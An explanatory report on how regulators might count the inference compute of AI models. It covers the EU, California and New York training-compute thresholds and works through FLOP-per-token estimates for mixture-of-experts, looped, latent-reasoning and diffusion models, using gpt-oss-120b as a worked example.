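# Counting the inference compute of AI models for regulation, per token and per reasoning chain

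## Inference compute and the rules that count training compute

Inference compute is the arithmetic that computers perform when they run a trained AI model, for instance to answer a user's question. Training compute is the arithmetic they perform to make the model. Laws in the European Union and California identify powerful models by their training compute, and a New York law will do the same from 1 January 2027. Since about 2024, however, developers have also made models more capable by using more inference compute for each answer, and the legal totals do not include it. Whether a regulator could count inference compute depends first on what it consists of.

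### Tokens, parameters and operations

A language model processes text in units called tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Software splits the user's question into tokens, and the model produces its answer one token at a time. The model turns input into output using a very large collection of numbers, called its parameters or weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

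During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and gradually adjusts its parameters. Running the trained model is called inference, and the parameters ordinarily stay fixed while it runs. One run of the input through the model's layers is a forward pass. In ordinary generation each forward pass yields one new token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes. Some models use all their parameters for every token, while others use only a small part, called the active parameters.

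The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A FLOP is a quantity of work. FLOP per second is a speed, the rate at which a chip gets through that work. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the first to the distance a car has travelled and the second to how fast it goes. A cluster of chips that sustains 10^18 FLOP per second needs about 116 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, and a cluster ten times as fast needs under twelve, but the quantity of work is the same. (Each step up in the exponent is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude.)

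The plural "FLOPs", a total number of operations, is easily confused with operations per second. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law-firm note by Harned, gives the maximum capacity of a data centre in FLOPs, the same unit as the training totals beside it, although the capacity is a speed.

### The thresholds as they stand

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That figure still stands in the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, which is consolidated as of 27 July 2026, the day the Digital Omnibus amendments entered into force. The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has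 been able to fine those providers since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Under guidelines that the Commission issued in 2025, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold may try to rebut the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical change makes that necessary.

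California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general and adaptable one) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because the threshold is part of the definition, there is no presumption for a developer to rebut. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after the main training run. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual gross revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. The law has been in force since January 2026.

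New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version, which aligns several key definitions with California's, on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The threshold is again 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A registration portal for large developers is already open. Congress could still displace the state rules, but as of late November 2026 the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

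The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set a reporting requirement for models above that number of operations. It was the first compute threshold in force anywhere. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

### Why regulators chose training compute

The EU figure is meant to capture the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). This works only if training compute tracks capability, which it has done fairly well for most of the past decade. Models with more parameters, trained on more data with more compute, have performed better along fairly regular curves, which researchers call scaling laws. Pistillo and colleagues add that the correspondence comes "with occasional surprising leaps", so a regulator can use training compute to judge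 roughly how capable a model is, but learns much less about which specific tasks it can do.

Counting training compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate the total before training begins, because the size of the model and the amount of data are design decisions, so a rule can apply before the model is built. Outsiders can check the figure afterwards, at least roughly, against what they know of the model, the data and the chips. A capability test has these advantages to a lesser degree, because it needs a finished model and people can dispute the choice of questions.

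Few developers reach the training-compute thresholds because training at that scale is expensive. Harned reports a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $7–10 million and one of 10^26 FLOP would cost $70–100 million. Those figures date from the debate over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and the price of compute has tended to fall since. Even at lower prices, a university group or a small company is unlikely to cross such a threshold by accident.

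Pistillo and colleagues defend the threshold only as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and they concede that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Definitions differ on which development activities count towards the total. Training still suits a threshold because it comes before release and produces one cumulative total for each model. Inference happens every time someone uses the model, and the amount of compute varies with each use.

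### Inference scaling

A developer can improve a model's answers without changing its parameters. The model can generate a long reasoning chain, a sequence of intermediate tokens, before its final answer. It can answer the same question many times, and a scoring method then picks the best attempt. It can also criticise and rewrite a draft. All of these methods require extra forward passes, and deliberately running more passes to get better results is called inference scaling.

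The technique became prominent in September 2024, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1. OpenAI published a chart showing that o1's performance on a difficult mathematics benchmark rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more compute used while answering. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, takes that chart as a sign that progress had begun to depend on a different input from the one regulators were watching.

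Ord distinguishes two uses of the extra inference. In *inference at deployment*, the system spends more computation on its reply to a user. In *inference during training*, a developer runs a model at great length on some task and then trains a model on the results. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have made o3, the successor to o1, partly in this way, by using many runs of o1 to generate training data. He reads the EU total as including inference during training, so this inference counts towards the threshold.

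Inference at deployment does not count toward a model's legal total, because Article 51 and SB 53 both refer to computation used in training. An operator could run a model on a single problem for a minute or a month without changing that total. Ord gives a hypothetical case in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference compute and perform at the level of a model trained with 10^27. The first model's training compute is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's, while the second's is 100 times the EU threshold and 10 times California's.

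Ord uses these numbers to illustrate a mechanism, not as a measurement. He also cautions that current methods of inference scaling often reach a plateau, beyond which more compute does not help. Models with large training runs benefit from longer reasoning too, so the most capable systems are still likely to exceed a training compute threshold. He concludes that the link between training compute and dangerous capability has weakened, but that this does not by itself justify abandoning the thresholds.

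The gap matters most when someone needs only a few very good answers. A commercial service could not afford to use 100,000 times as much inference compute on every request. But Ord points out that a person who wants help with one step of building a weapon would pay for the extra compute only on the handful of questions that matter, so more models can reach the necessary performance.

Several models working together can raise a similar problem. Harned describes Mixture of Agents, in which researchers passed the outputs of some language models to others as additional input. A combination of six openly available models, each trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test that approximates human preferences between chatbot answers. A preference test is weak evidence about hazardous skills, but the result shows that performance can come from how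 models are combined at run time. It is unclear which training total a regulator should look at in such cases.

European regulators have some flexibility because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, and the code of practice accompanying the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account. Ord notes that California could not switch to a capability threshold under SB 53 as currently written.

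### Per token, per request and in total

A proposal to count inference compute as well can refer to at least three quantities. Compute per token is the computation used for one token. Compute per request is all the computation the system does between receiving a question and delivering the answer. Aggregate serving compute is the total a provider uses for all its users over some period.

The three differ by many orders of magnitude, and published figures do not always make clear which one they describe. Pistillo and colleagues define inference compute as the operations used in "a single inference". They quote an estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP for one inference. The second figure fits one token, because GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and one multiplication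 and one addition for each comes to 3.5 × 10^11 operations. The 10^12 inferences that the estimate equates with the training run are therefore a trillion tokens, or about a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. For answers of that length, a reader who took "inference" to mean "request" would be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for any one token. Suppose a user gives it a question of 1,000 tokens, and it generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning and an answer of 1,000 tokens. Compute per token is the compute used for one of these tokens. Compute per request covers all 22,000, although the answer makes up only 1,000 of the 21,000 that the model generated. If the reasoning had stopped after 2,000 tokens, the request would have totaled 4,000 tokens, with the same model and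 the same training compute. Aggregate compute also depends on the number of requests. A million of the 22,000-token requests a day would total 22 billion tokens a day.

Pistillo and colleagues observe that the aggregate inference compute of a widely used system can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. But this total does not show how much compute goes into each answer. It is the compute per request multiplied by the number of requests, and a provider with a fixed stock of chips has to trade one against the other. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks, which leaves the provider's total unchanged.

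### What a count would be for

The right measure of inference compute depends on its purpose. For identifying risky models, the relevant measure is close to compute per request, specifically the most compute a determined user could usefully use on one hard task. An average over ordinary traffic would understate this amount because most questions are easy. Total compute across all requests would be an even worse measure, because it would flag a weak but popular chatbot and miss a powerful system that a few people run at great length.

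Evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities must also decide how much compute to allow per attempt. Ord argues that testing a single forward pass, without reasoning tokens, is not enough if people could run the model with far more compute. The budget should include discarded attempts and the compute used by any second model that scores them, since an attacker could use those too. If the budget is too small, the test will understate what people could do with the model.

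Energy reporting calls for aggregate inference compute, including computation that didn't improve an answer, because all of it uses electricity. FLOP are only a rough guide to electricity use, because chips differ in how much energy they need per operation and also draw power while moving data or waiting. Metering energy at the data centre may well be better.

The fourth purpose is verification, for example of an agreement between states or companies to limit their compute use. Inspectors need a quantity they can check without trusting the party under inspection, which favours measuring hardware. A cluster with a peak speed of 10^18 FLOP per second can perform at most 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP in a day. This limit covers training and inference together, and it does not show whether the cluster handled one enormous request or a million small ones. Inspectors must also know where the chips are. Ord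 points out that operators can spread inference across many sites more easily than training, so watching only the largest data centres would miss some of it.

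## What one token costs to compute

A language model with N active parameters performs about 2N FLOP for each token it processes, or about 10^10 FLOP for gpt-oss-120b. The estimate is popular because it requires only the number of active parameters. It works well for ordinary models on short texts but becomes too low as the text gets longer. It is wrong by a factor of ten or more for some newer designs, which need their own formulas.

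### Two operations per weight

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up each token in a table, called the embedding, to get a list of numbers (2,880 of them in gpt-oss-120b). The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which replaces it with a new list. An output layer turns the last list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to pick the next token.

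Most of the work inside a layer is multiplying such lists by grids of weights. To get one number of the new list, the computer multiplies each number of the old list by a weight and adds up the products. A grid that turns three numbers into two has six weights, and using it takes six multiplications and six additions, if each sum starts from zero. The computer uses each weight once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, so N weights take 2N FLOP per token.

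*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives this figure by counting a transformer's operations. In the standard design of the time, a layer of width d has four grids of d × d weights for attention (explained below) and two larger grids of d × 4d, so each layer has about 12 × d² weights. The forward pass takes two FLOP per weight, plus a term for attention. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. This gives the usual estimate of training compute, 6N FLOP per training token.

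*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares the shortcut with a longer count that includes the embedding, the attention step and the output layer. For six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, the longer count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the shortcut. The comparison is for training, but the ratios also apply to inference, because both counts assume that the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass.

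Researchers who plan for a model's whole life add 6N FLOP for each training token to 2N for each token processed in use, where N is the number of parameters. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), a model with a billion parameters that trains on 27.4 billion tokens and then processes 50 billion in use needs 2.64 × 10^20 FLOP in total, including 1.0 × 10^20 for the tokens in use.

### Active and total parameters

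In 2020 it was usually clear what N meant, because a typical model used all its weights for every token. But in a mixture-of-experts model, most of each layer is split into many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks only a few of them for each token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts in each of its 36 layers. The router scores all 128 and sends the token through the four highest-scoring ones. The other 124 add to the model's size but aren't used to process that token.

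The model card gives enough detail to recalculate the number of active parameters. The experts hold 114.71 billion of the model's 116.83 billion parameters, and each token uses four of the 128 experts, or 3.58 billion parameters. Each token also uses the 0.96 billion attention weights and an output layer of 0.58 billion. The total is 5.12 billion, compared with OpenAI's figure of 5.13 billion.

If N counts only active parameters, 2N is 1.03 × 10^10 FLOP per token. Counting total parameters would give 2.34 × 10^11, 23 times as much, but only the smaller figure describes the arithmetic. The total still matters for memory, because the hardware has to keep every expert available in case the next token uses it. The model may well use most of its experts over a long answer, but this doesn't change the count per token, since each token goes through only four experts per layer.

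Ranking models by total size can therefore mislead. The smaller model in the same release, gpt-oss-20b, has 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active. gpt-oss-120b is 5.6 times as large but does only 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token. If a reporting form had a field for "the number of parameters", a developer could correctly enter either of two numbers for gpt-oss-120b, one more than ten times the other.

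A smaller ambiguity is whether N should include the vocabulary parameters. Looking up a token in the embedding table takes no arithmetic, but the output layer requires multiplying by a large matrix. Kaplan and colleagues left both out of N. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that leaving out the output layer makes the compute estimate roughly 10% too low for the larger models in its comparison and roughly 90% too low for the smallest. In the small models of *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), the embedding table and output layer make up between 15% and 67% of all parameters. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) avoids the problem by adding a separate term for the vocabulary, and notes that the formula reduces to 2N for large enough models.

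OpenAI counts the output layer as active but not the embedding, which matches the arithmetic the model performs. The estimate for gpt-oss-120b would be 9.1 × 10^9 FLOP per token if neither were counted and 1.14 × 10^10 if both were. This 25% spread is small compared with a factor of 23, but a rule with a numerical threshold would have to specify which of the two layers count.

### The attention term

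Not all of the arithmetic involves parameters. Each layer has an attention step, in which the current token draws on the tokens before it. The layer derives three lists of numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The result determines how much weight that earlier token gets, and the layer then adds up all the values in those proportions. (Software keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, so the model computes them only once.)

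For every token in the context, the computer thus works through one key and one value, at two FLOP per number each time. A layer does this in several parallel heads. If d is the number of heads multiplied by the length of each head's query, L the number of layers and t the number of tokens in the context, then

attention FLOP per token ≈ 4 × L × d × t

Hoffmann and colleagues count both products this way. The term in Kaplan and colleagues' paper is half as large, 2 × L × d × t. The two terms agree if t in Kaplan and colleagues' term is the length of a finished text and the result is averaged over that text, because a token has on average only half of the text before it. For a single token with t tokens already in the context, the term is 4 × L × d × t.

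Kaplan and colleagues then dropped the attention term from their estimate of training compute. By their formula, attention takes as much compute as the weights only when the context length in tokens is twelve times the model's width, and most of their training runs used texts of 1,024 tokens. Leaving the term out was reasonable for texts that short, but it may not be for a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers.

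In gpt-oss-120b, half of the 36 layers attend to the whole context and the other half only to the most recent 128 tokens, so the calculation must treat them separately. Each layer has 64 heads with queries of 64 numbers, so d is 64 × 64 = 4,096. Using the model's width of 2,880 instead would make the result 30% too low. Groups of eight heads share the same keys and values, which saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because each head still makes its own comparisons. The 18 full layers require 4 × 18 × 4,096 = 294,912 FLOP for each token in the context. The 18 window layers require the same amount per token, but for at most 128 tokens, so they never exceed 3.8 × 10^7 FLOP.

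| Tokens in the context | Weights (2N) | Attention | Total per token | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (end of the question) | 1.03 × 10^10 | 0.03 × 10^10 | 1.06 × 10^10 | 3% |
| 11,000 (halfway) | 1.03 × 10^10 | 0.33 × 10^10 | 1.35 × 10^10 | 24% |
| 22,000 (end of the answer) | 1.03 × 10^10 | 0.65 × 10^10 | 1.68 × 10^10 | 39% |
| 131,072 (longest context) | 1.03 × 10^10 | 3.87 × 10^10 | 4.90 × 10^10 | 79% |

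The last token of the answer takes about 1.6 times as much arithmetic as the first token after the question. Attention begins to take more arithmetic than the weights at a context of about 34,700 tokens. If all 36 layers attended to the whole context, this would happen at about 17,400 tokens.

Attention for each new token covers one more token than the last, so the total over T tokens grows as 1 + 2 + 3 + ... + T, which is about T²/2. Attention for the whole text then takes about 2 × L × d × T² FLOP, which grows with the square of the length. In the worked case, attention for all 22,000 tokens takes 7.2 × 10^13 FLOP, about a third of the computation that the weights require for the same tokens. With 44,000 tokens, the computation for the weights would double, while attention would nearly quadruple, to 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP.

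Someone can change the attention windows of an open model after its release. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) describes a search for the full-attention layers of gpt-oss-120b that could work with a window of 8,192 tokens. At a context of 22,000 tokens, each converted layer would need 1.3 × 10^8 FLOP per token for attention instead of 3.6 × 10^8. So a modified copy of an open model can need a different amount of compute per token on long texts even if its active parameters stay the same.

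Running time only partly follows the FLOP count. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) extrapolates the gpt-oss design to about 5 trillion parameters. Removing the attention windows doubles the part of the attention time that grows with context, as the formula predicts. But giving the model eight times as many sets of keys and values multiplies that time by eight, even though the number of multiplications stays the same, because the extra keys and values must be fetched from memory.

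### Reading and writing

Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. Software usually processes the whole question in one forward pass, while each token of the answer needs its own, but a pass over 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 times the arithmetic of a pass over one because every token goes through the same weights. The attention formula is also the same. Reading saves arithmetic only in the output layer, which has to score possible next tokens just once, at the end of the question. For gpt-oss-120b, skipping that layer for the other 999 tokens of a 1,000-token question saves 1.2 × 10^9 FLOP per token, or 11% of 2N.

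Prices suggest a much larger difference between input and output tokens. According to Ermon's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, his company Inception charges $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.75 per million output tokens for its latest language model, a ratio of 3.75. Mercury is a diffusion model, a type that does need extra arithmetic to generate output, as explained below. In ordinary models, such a gap has a different cause. When a model generates text for a single user, moving its weights and stored keys and values from memory to the processor takes far longer than the arithmetic, according to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). When it processes input, one transfer of the weights serves many tokens at once. An output token therefore occupies the hardware for longer than an input token, even though the FLOP are nearly equal.

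The amount of compute used therefore can't reliably be inferred from a bill. Inception also launched Mercury 2.5 at an 80% discount on both prices, which didn't change the number of operations needed to compute a token.

### Models that repeat their layers

So far, anyone has been able to calculate the compute a token takes from the model's design and the length of the text. But a recurrent-depth or looped model runs the same layers several times for each token, and the number of repeats can vary.

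Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model of this kind, called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two opening layers process the input, a block of four layers then runs r times on its own output, and two closing layers produce the prediction. The opening and closing layers have about 1.5 billion parameters, the repeated block another 1.5 billion, and the embedding, which doubles as the output layer, 0.5 billion. The adjusted formula is

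FLOP per token ≈ 2 × (N_fixed + r × N_loop)

where N_fixed covers everything that runs once, including the output layer. The attention inside the repeated block also happens r times. At 32 repeats, the average during training, the formula gives 2 × (2 + 32 × 1.5) billion, or 10^11 FLOP. Plain 2N would give 7 × 10^9, which is too low by a factor of 14. The larger figure agrees with the comparison that Geiping and colleagues draw themselves, to an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

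Huginn solved none of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, with one pass through its repeated block, but solved 35% to 42% of them with 32 passes, depending on how strict the marking was. The weights are the same in both cases, and the gain doesn't depend on a longer chain of tokens.

Geiping and colleagues also let the model stop early, once another repeat hardly changed its prediction. It then used on average 3.5 more repeats per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. Tokens in the same sentence can therefore take different amounts of compute, and calculating the total requires a record of how many times the block ran.

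Several papers from 2026 calculate compute per token in much the same way. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) counts the opening and closing layers once each and the shared block r times, where r is the number of loops. In *LoopMTP* (2026), a model that runs its shared layers three to nine times uses 2.49 to 7.05 times as much compute per token as an ordinary model of the same size. These multiples are lower than the number of loops because the output layer runs only once.

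Looped models are still uncommon but no longer tiny. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Loopie, a mixture-of-experts model that runs every layer twice and has 20 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. The paper compares it with an ordinary model that has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active. Gao and colleagues estimate that Loopie's layers do 1.42 times as much arithmetic per token as the ordinary model's, even though Loopie has fewer active parameters. They call the comparison "compute-matched" because they matched the two models by measured training time, not by FLOP.

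Such counts can easily diverge. Gao and colleagues argue that Huginn should be compared with an ordinary model of 112 billion parameters, a figure they get by multiplying all 3.5 billion of its parameters by 32. But only 1.5 billion of those parameters are used repeatedly, so the 50 billion that Geiping and colleagues give is the better figure for inference. For training, Geiping and colleagues put the equivalent at about 32 billion, which is lower because the backward pass went through only the last eight repeats.

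Papers also define N differently. *Byte Language Models* (2026) has a looped model with four passes, and it counts each shared weight once in N but includes all four passes in the compute figure. *Parcae* (2026) includes the repeats in the parameter count, so a single layer with N parameters that runs ten times has 10N "effective parameters". Either convention works by itself, but putting N from a paper of the first kind into the formula of the second would leave every repeat out of the compute estimate.

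Developers can also add loops to an existing model with little extra training. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes converting Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an ordinary open model, into a looped one. The conversion took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.5% of the compute used in the original training. When the converted model runs its layers twice, it uses 6.3 × 10^9 FLOP per token, against about 3.4 × 10^9 for the original under the 2N rule. The compute per token thus almost doubles, while the total training compute, which is what counts toward a training threshold, barely increases. If gpt-oss-120b ran its 36 layers twice, its compute would rise from 1.03 × 10^10 to 1.94 × 10^10 FLOP per token, again with the same number of parameters.

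### Reasoning without tokens

A model can also reason in steps that produce no text. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, called Coconut. An ordinary model ends each forward pass by turning its final hidden state, a list of numbers, into a token, which becomes the next input. During its reasoning phase, Coconut skips this conversion and uses the hidden state itself as the next input. It switches to ordinary tokens to answer.

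Each of these hidden steps is a full forward pass, apart from the output layer. If the model processes T tokens and takes H hidden steps, the weights cost

total FLOP ≈ 2N × T + 2 × (N − N_out) × H

where N_out is the size of the output layer. Attention comes on top as before, since later steps look back on hidden steps too. Suppose that gpt-oss-120b could do its reasoning in this way and took 20,000 hidden steps instead of writing 20,000 tokens. Each step would still cost 9.1 × 10^9 FLOP, about nine-tenths of a normal token. But a log of tokens would contain only the question and the answer, 2,000 in all, and an estimate based on it would come to about a tenth of the real work.

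That example is deliberately unfavourable, because a model may need fewer hidden steps than written ones. Hao and colleagues trained Coconut by replacing written reasoning steps with hidden ones, a few at a time. On logic puzzles that require planning, it was more accurate than a model that wrote out its reasoning and generated far fewer tokens.

However, they ran these experiments on GPT-2, which is very small by current standards. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) points out that the approach does worse than written reasoning in mathematics, and that it is hard to train because nobody has examples of correct hidden thoughts. Looped models have progressed further. Both approaches raise the same difficulty for a regulator, because a model can work longer on a problem without writing more tokens.

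### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models work on many tokens at once and revise them over several passes. Google's DiffusionGemma, an open model released in June 2026, has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.85 billion are active. It starts from a block of 256 random tokens. In each pass it processes the whole block, keeps the tokens it is fairly certain of and replaces the others with new random ones. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, it stops when its predictions have settled, and one further pass then stores the finished block as context for the next block.

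All 256 positions go through the weights in every pass. With S passes of revision, a full block therefore costs 2N × 256 × (S + 1), and dividing by 256 gives

FLOP per finished token ≈ 2N × (S + 1)

Google DeepMind reports an average of about 12 passes, so a finished token takes roughly 13 × 7.7 × 10^9 = 1.0 × 10^11 FLOP. An ordinary model with the same active parameters would need 7.7 × 10^9 FLOP. The attention term grows too, because every pass computes attention over the earlier text. If the answer ends in the middle of a block, each useful token takes even more compute.

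DiffusionGemma performs about 13 times as much arithmetic as an ordinary model to generate 256 tokens, but a count of forward passes would make it appear to need about 20 times less, because it uses about 13 passes instead of 256. The design makes sense when a chip serves a single user, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory and can do the extra arithmetic in the meantime. In a busy data centre, operators can fill that time with other users' requests. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) therefore warn in *DiffusionGemma*, Google's launch announcement, that the model can cost more to serve there. They also report that its output is of lower quality than that of the ordinary model it derives from.

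The number of passes isn't fixed either. Google recommends a limit of 48 and says that 12 to 16 are typical, with fewer for simple prompts and structured tasks such as code. At the limit, a finished token would require 3.8 × 10^11 FLOP, almost four times the average. With older diffusion models, the user alone chooses the number of passes. *Reviser* (2026) calculates that SEDD, an earlier research model, needs 5.1 × 10^11 FLOP to produce 128 tokens in 32 passes and 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP, about 64 times as much, to produce the same number in 2,048 passes.

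Larger models and commercial products also use diffusion. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters. Inception sells access to its Mercury models, and The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* describes one that reasons before it answers. Ermon's announcement of the successor gives its speed and price but not its parameter count or number of passes, so an outsider cannot apply the formula.

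### Equal token counts, unequal texts

Even for ordinary models, FLOP per token is an awkward basis for comparison because a token isn't a fixed amount of text. Each developer chooses a vocabulary of text pieces, and software called a tokenizer splits text using only those pieces. A long word may be one token for one model and three for another.

The compute needed to process a text depends on how the tokenizer splits it. Kaplan and colleagues' training text has 16.2 billion words and takes up 96 gigabytes. Their tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, split it into 22.9 billion tokens, or 1.4 per word. A model that reads one byte at a time would process the same text as 96 billion tokens, 4.2 times as many. At equal N, and leaving attention aside, it would need 4.2 times as much compute.

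Vocabularies based on pieces of words also differ from one another, though less than they differ from single bytes. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b has 201,088 entries, and DiffusionGemma's has about 262,000. Geiping and colleagues used 65,536 entries and built them from the kind of text their model would mostly handle, with much code and mathematics, so that such text would take fewer tokens. The gap in token counts between two tokenizers can therefore depend on whether the text is a computer program or a newspaper article.

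Suppose a second model has as many active parameters as gpt-oss-120b, but its tokenizer splits the 1,000-token answer into 1,200 tokens. Both models use the same FLOP per token, so the second needs 20% more compute to write the same answer. If both stop after 1,000 tokens, they have used about the same compute, but the second has written a sixth less text.

A larger vocabulary also increases the compute per token, because it requires a larger output layer. With the 50,257-entry vocabulary used by Kaplan and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b would use about 8% fewer FLOP per token. But if the smaller vocabulary split a text into over 9% more tokens, processing that text would take more FLOP in total. A fair comparison of two models would count all the operations each one uses to finish the same task.

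## Which operations count

There are two ways to count the operations a task took. One is to calculate them from the model's design and the length of the text. The other is to estimate them from the number of chips used, how long they ran and how fast. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two for training, but for inference a careless estimate from the chips can be fifty times too high. Even careful estimates can differ, because serving software performs some operations that never affect the answer and skips others that a simple formula includes.

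### Counting from the design and from the chips

The architecture-based method is the 2N rule plus a term for attention. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers. The European Commission (2025) gives the formula in its guidelines on training compute:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (not parameters), L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips reach. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

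Providers may choose either method, as long as they believe the result to be accurate within 30% of the figure they report. That margin is tight for a formula that leaves out attention. The guidelines offer such a formula for training, and a footnote permits it if the model has significantly more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. This is probably a slip, because the condition Kaplan and colleagues derived concerns the model's width. Read literally, the footnote would let a provider leave out attention for a model with only a million parameters at a context of 131,072 tokens. For gpt-oss-120b and its 22,000-token request, the weights alone take 2.3 × 10^14 FLOP and the full count is 3.0 × 10^14, so a provider who left out attention would narrowly miss the 30% margin.

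*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the two methods on 23 training runs and found that their results differed by a factor of about 1.4. It put utilisation in language-model training at 20% to 60%. Training keeps chips fairly busy because it processes many tokens at once, so a chip uses each weight it fetches from memory in many multiplications.

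Generating text for one user leaves a chip mostly idle, because fetching the model's weights from memory takes far longer than the arithmetic. OpenAI distributes gpt-oss-120b with its expert weights at a little over 4 bits each and most of the others at 16 bits, so the active weights take up about 5 gigabytes. A hypothetical chip might perform 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak and fetch 5,000 gigabytes per second. (A US export rule in the Federal Register (2026) places Nvidia's H200 below 6,500 gigabytes per second.) It would take a millisecond to fetch the weights and about ten microseconds to do the arithmetic for one token, so its utilisation would be about 1% at best.

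Operators raise utilisation by serving many users together, so that one fetch covers many tokens. This helps less in a mixture-of-experts model, because different tokens need different experts. If 100 users each generate a token and the router spreads its choices evenly, the tokens together use about 96% of the experts. The chip then has to fetch about 61 gigabytes instead of 5, and utilisation rises to only about 8%. Reading the 1,000-token question requires fetching nearly as much data but doing ten times as much arithmetic, which could bring utilisation to around 70%. A single request therefore has no typical utilisation, because utilisation depends on how much of the request is reading and how many other users share the chip.

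These are idealised calculations, not measurements, but they show why training figures don't apply to inference. At one millisecond per token, gpt-oss-120b takes 21 seconds of chip time to generate the 21,000 tokens in the worked case. With the Commission's 50% utilisation, the hardware formula gives 1.05 × 10^16 FLOP. The computation with the weights takes 2.2 × 10^14 FLOP, about a fiftieth of that.

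Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both estimates and average them. Their main text uses the geometric mean and their annex uses the harmonic mean. The two means are nearly equal when the estimates are 1.4 times apart, but when the estimates are 50 times apart, the geometric mean is about seven times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean about twice. With a gap that large, it would be better to find out which estimate is wrong than to average them.

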